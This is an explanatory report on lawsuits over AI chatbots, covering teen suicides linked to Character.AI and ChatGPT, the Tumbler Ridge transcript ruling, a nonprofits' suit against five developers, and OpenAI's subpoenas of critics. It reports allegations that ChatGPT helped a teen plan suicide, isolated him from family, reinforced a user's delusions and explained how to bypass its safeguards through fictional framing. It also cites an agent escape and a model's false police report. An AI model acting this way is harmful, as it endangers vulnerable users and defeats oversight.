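Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. That October she sued the company that runs Character.AI, its founders, and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that they had released a dangerous product to children without adequate warnings.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product-liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue, including against Google.

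The ruling was important for other families because a different answer could have ended many such cases before discovery. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

One sentence in her ruling could also help developers. She wrote that a plaintiff's knowledge of a product's risks "likewise extinguishes proximate cause", the legal link between a defect and an injury, and Bloom quoted this a month later in the Tesla case. A company could therefore argue that a user who had read and understood its warnings accepted the danger, though that argument is less convincing when the user is 14.

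In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any jury heard the evidence. They did not disclose the terms.

Character.AI announced new protections for minors around the time Garcia sued, and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations a year later. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. Garcia's suit had generated much of that coverage, so it probably contributed to the ban, but the ban came before the settlement and was not one of its terms.

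### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they had the most important evidence before they sued.

By the Raines' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If the flags are accurate, OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger, but the company did not respond effectively. The following year, its staff similarly let a hacking test continue after an alert.

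OpenAI had said that ChatGPT directs people in crisis to professional help. On the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged in a post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This limitation mattered because Adam had used ChatGPT for months. The Raines also allege, as Florida did in its later suit, that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They say it cut months of planned safety work to a week to release the model before a Google launch.

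In October the Raines amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had weakened its protections on purpose. They compared successive versions of the company's published rules for its models. They allege that earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that from May 2024 it was supposed to stay in the conversation. Anyone could have made this comparison, but the family needs internal documents or sworn testimony to learn why OpenAI changed the rules.

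OpenAI denied responsibility in its November answer, attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that Adam had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years beforehand and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

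Both sides' counts could be right. If ChatGPT referred Adam to a crisis line 100 times and also helped him prepare, OpenAI's statement about referrals was true even though the impression that its safeguards would protect him was false. OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted the conversations selectively, but it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders couldn't check whether the missing context changed what the quoted passages meant.

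At that point the allegations were disputed, and no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

#### What changed after the suit

The Raines' lawsuit asked the court to order OpenAI to introduce parental controls. In its post on the day of the suit, OpenAI referred to recent "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. A week later, it announced that it would introduce parental controls within a month, and it released them on September 29.

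The suit very likely affected the timing. It is harder to show that OpenAI would not have introduced the controls without it, because the company said the work was already under way, and the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that same month. No court ordered the controls. Internal emails from August 2025 could settle the question if they are ever disclosed.

#### Families without the transcripts

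Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. According to the estate, OpenAI refused to hand over the full conversations. Adams's relatives could see only the parts her son had posted online.

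Someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot has usually never agreed to the developer's terms, but they also have no saved chats and may need a court order to find out what the chatbot said.

### The Tumbler Ridge transcripts

A dispute over who may read such conversations was reaching a critical point in early December 2026. On February 10 of that year, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

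Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that lawyers announced 30 new suits at the start of September, and that the province's premier, David Eby, blamed them on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

OpenAI and Altman wanted the transcripts sealed. On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California refused, ruling that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports how she answered each argument.

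| Reason for secrecy | Who raised it | Corley's answer |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's privacy law | OpenAI | Too vague, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in over a month |
| The continuing police investigation | OpenAI | The police had not asked for secrecy |
| The Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits disclosure of users' messages | OpenAI | OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT |
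| Possible sexual content involving a minor | The plaintiffs | Refused, because how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor is a central issue |
| Advice on explosives and other weapons | The plaintiffs | Granted, with the parties to propose narrow redactions |

Much of the material was already public. *Mother Jones* had published two articles quoting conversations the shooter reportedly had with ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT allegedly told her how to get past its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. Corley thought this publicity made a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate".

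As of December 6, the release was two days away. The transcripts should show what ChatGPT said, and perhaps whether its safeguards worked as OpenAI had described, but they won't show what OpenAI's staff knew or why they did not call the police. Corley did not decide whether the company had been negligent.

Her ruling on the Stored Communications Act could help other plaintiffs, but it is narrow because she found only that OpenAI had failed to make its case. Another developer might succeed with better arguments. There are also good reasons to keep some transcripts private. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and friends who never agreed to be discussed, and a company that defended those secrets in court would be helping its users. That argument is much weaker when the user is dead and the conversations are the main evidence about eight killings, especially when the defendants are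 the ones asking for secrecy.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco state court. They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which California's Attorney General used against OpenAI four days later. The nonprofits do not base their case on a death or a saved chat.

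Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accepts the companies' own warnings, whereas most challengers say that a developer has understated a danger. It summarises what the companies have said about catastrophic cyberattacks, biological weapons and runaway self-improvement, then adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It argues that a company which believes this, and has no reliable way to control its models, should not be building more powerful ones.

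A party's own statements are generally admissible against it, so the companies will struggle to keep these out. How much they prove is another matter. The quotations span more than a decade and were made for different purposes:

- Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been partly joking.
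- Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. That could cover many outcomes short of everyone dying.
- Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 filing for investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits.

The events of 2026 are better evidence. The complaint cites the escape at OpenAI, the breach of an Australian government health database and a false report sent to the Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model. These events show that the companies have lost control of their agents before, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

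#### What the nonprofits want, and whether they can ask for it

The nonprofits want a court order, not damages. They are asking for a halt to the development of advanced AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). That is far more than any family has asked for. A judge who accepted every allegation could still prefer a smaller remedy, such as better isolation for tests.

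Standing is the more immediate problem. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

The nonprofits' best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 2023. A doctors' group had used staff time to respond to an insurer's policy that it believed harmed patients. The court held that this time could count as lost money if it served a mission the group already had and was separate from the cost of suing. An organisation that diverted staff from other work to help people cope with AI-enabled attacks would have a reasonable argument that it had lost money in the same way. One founded to campaign against advanced AI might find it harder to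 show what other work its staff were diverted from.

The companies can also say that their warnings show responsible behaviour, and that punishing candour would teach developers to keep quiet. They can argue that Congress or California's legislature should decide whether to halt an industry. SB 53 gives that second argument some support, because California's legislature chose to regulate frontier development instead of banning it.

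The point about candour is worth taking seriously, because SB 53's penalties already give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. But a company that warns of disaster while reassuring its customers should expect people to quote the warnings too.

If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the nonprofits could seek the companies' internal estimates of these dangers. The companies could also examine the nonprofits' budgets, since the nonprofits' standing to sue depends on what they spent and why.

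### When a developer uses discovery against its critics

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it over its shift towards a profit-making business. In that case, which went to trial in 2026, OpenAI sought records from nonprofits that were not suing it.

Discovery in Musk's case made some of OpenAI's internal conflicts public. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, confirmed in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors before they fired Altman in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The accusation matters because directors can't oversee safety if a chief executive misleads them. But Sutskever had relied heavily on material from one colleague, Mira Murati, and his testimony about the memo does not contradict any published test result. The testimony is better evidence about trust among OpenAI's leaders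 than about how the company tested its models.

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin said the subpoena asked for private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project also received a subpoena, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted details of the group's funding and its communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and others. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

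Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating them. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of the request to Encode, because an organisation that files a brief in a lawsuit can expect questions about its ties to the party it supports. But messages about a state safety bill had little to do with Musk's case, and the Midas Project had not taken part in that case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

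According to Calvin, Encode objected and did not hand over the messages, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter. The governor signed SB 53 that September, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it twice in the following year. The subpoenas did not silence either group, but Johnston said that insurers cited the subpoena when they refused to cover his organisation.

A small group may not be able to afford a lawyer to narrow such a demand, and its files may name insiders who spoke in confidence. Critics who might be subpoenaed should decide early which records they need to keep. Deleting relevant messages after they receive a subpoena or begin to expect a lawsuit can put them in serious legal trouble.
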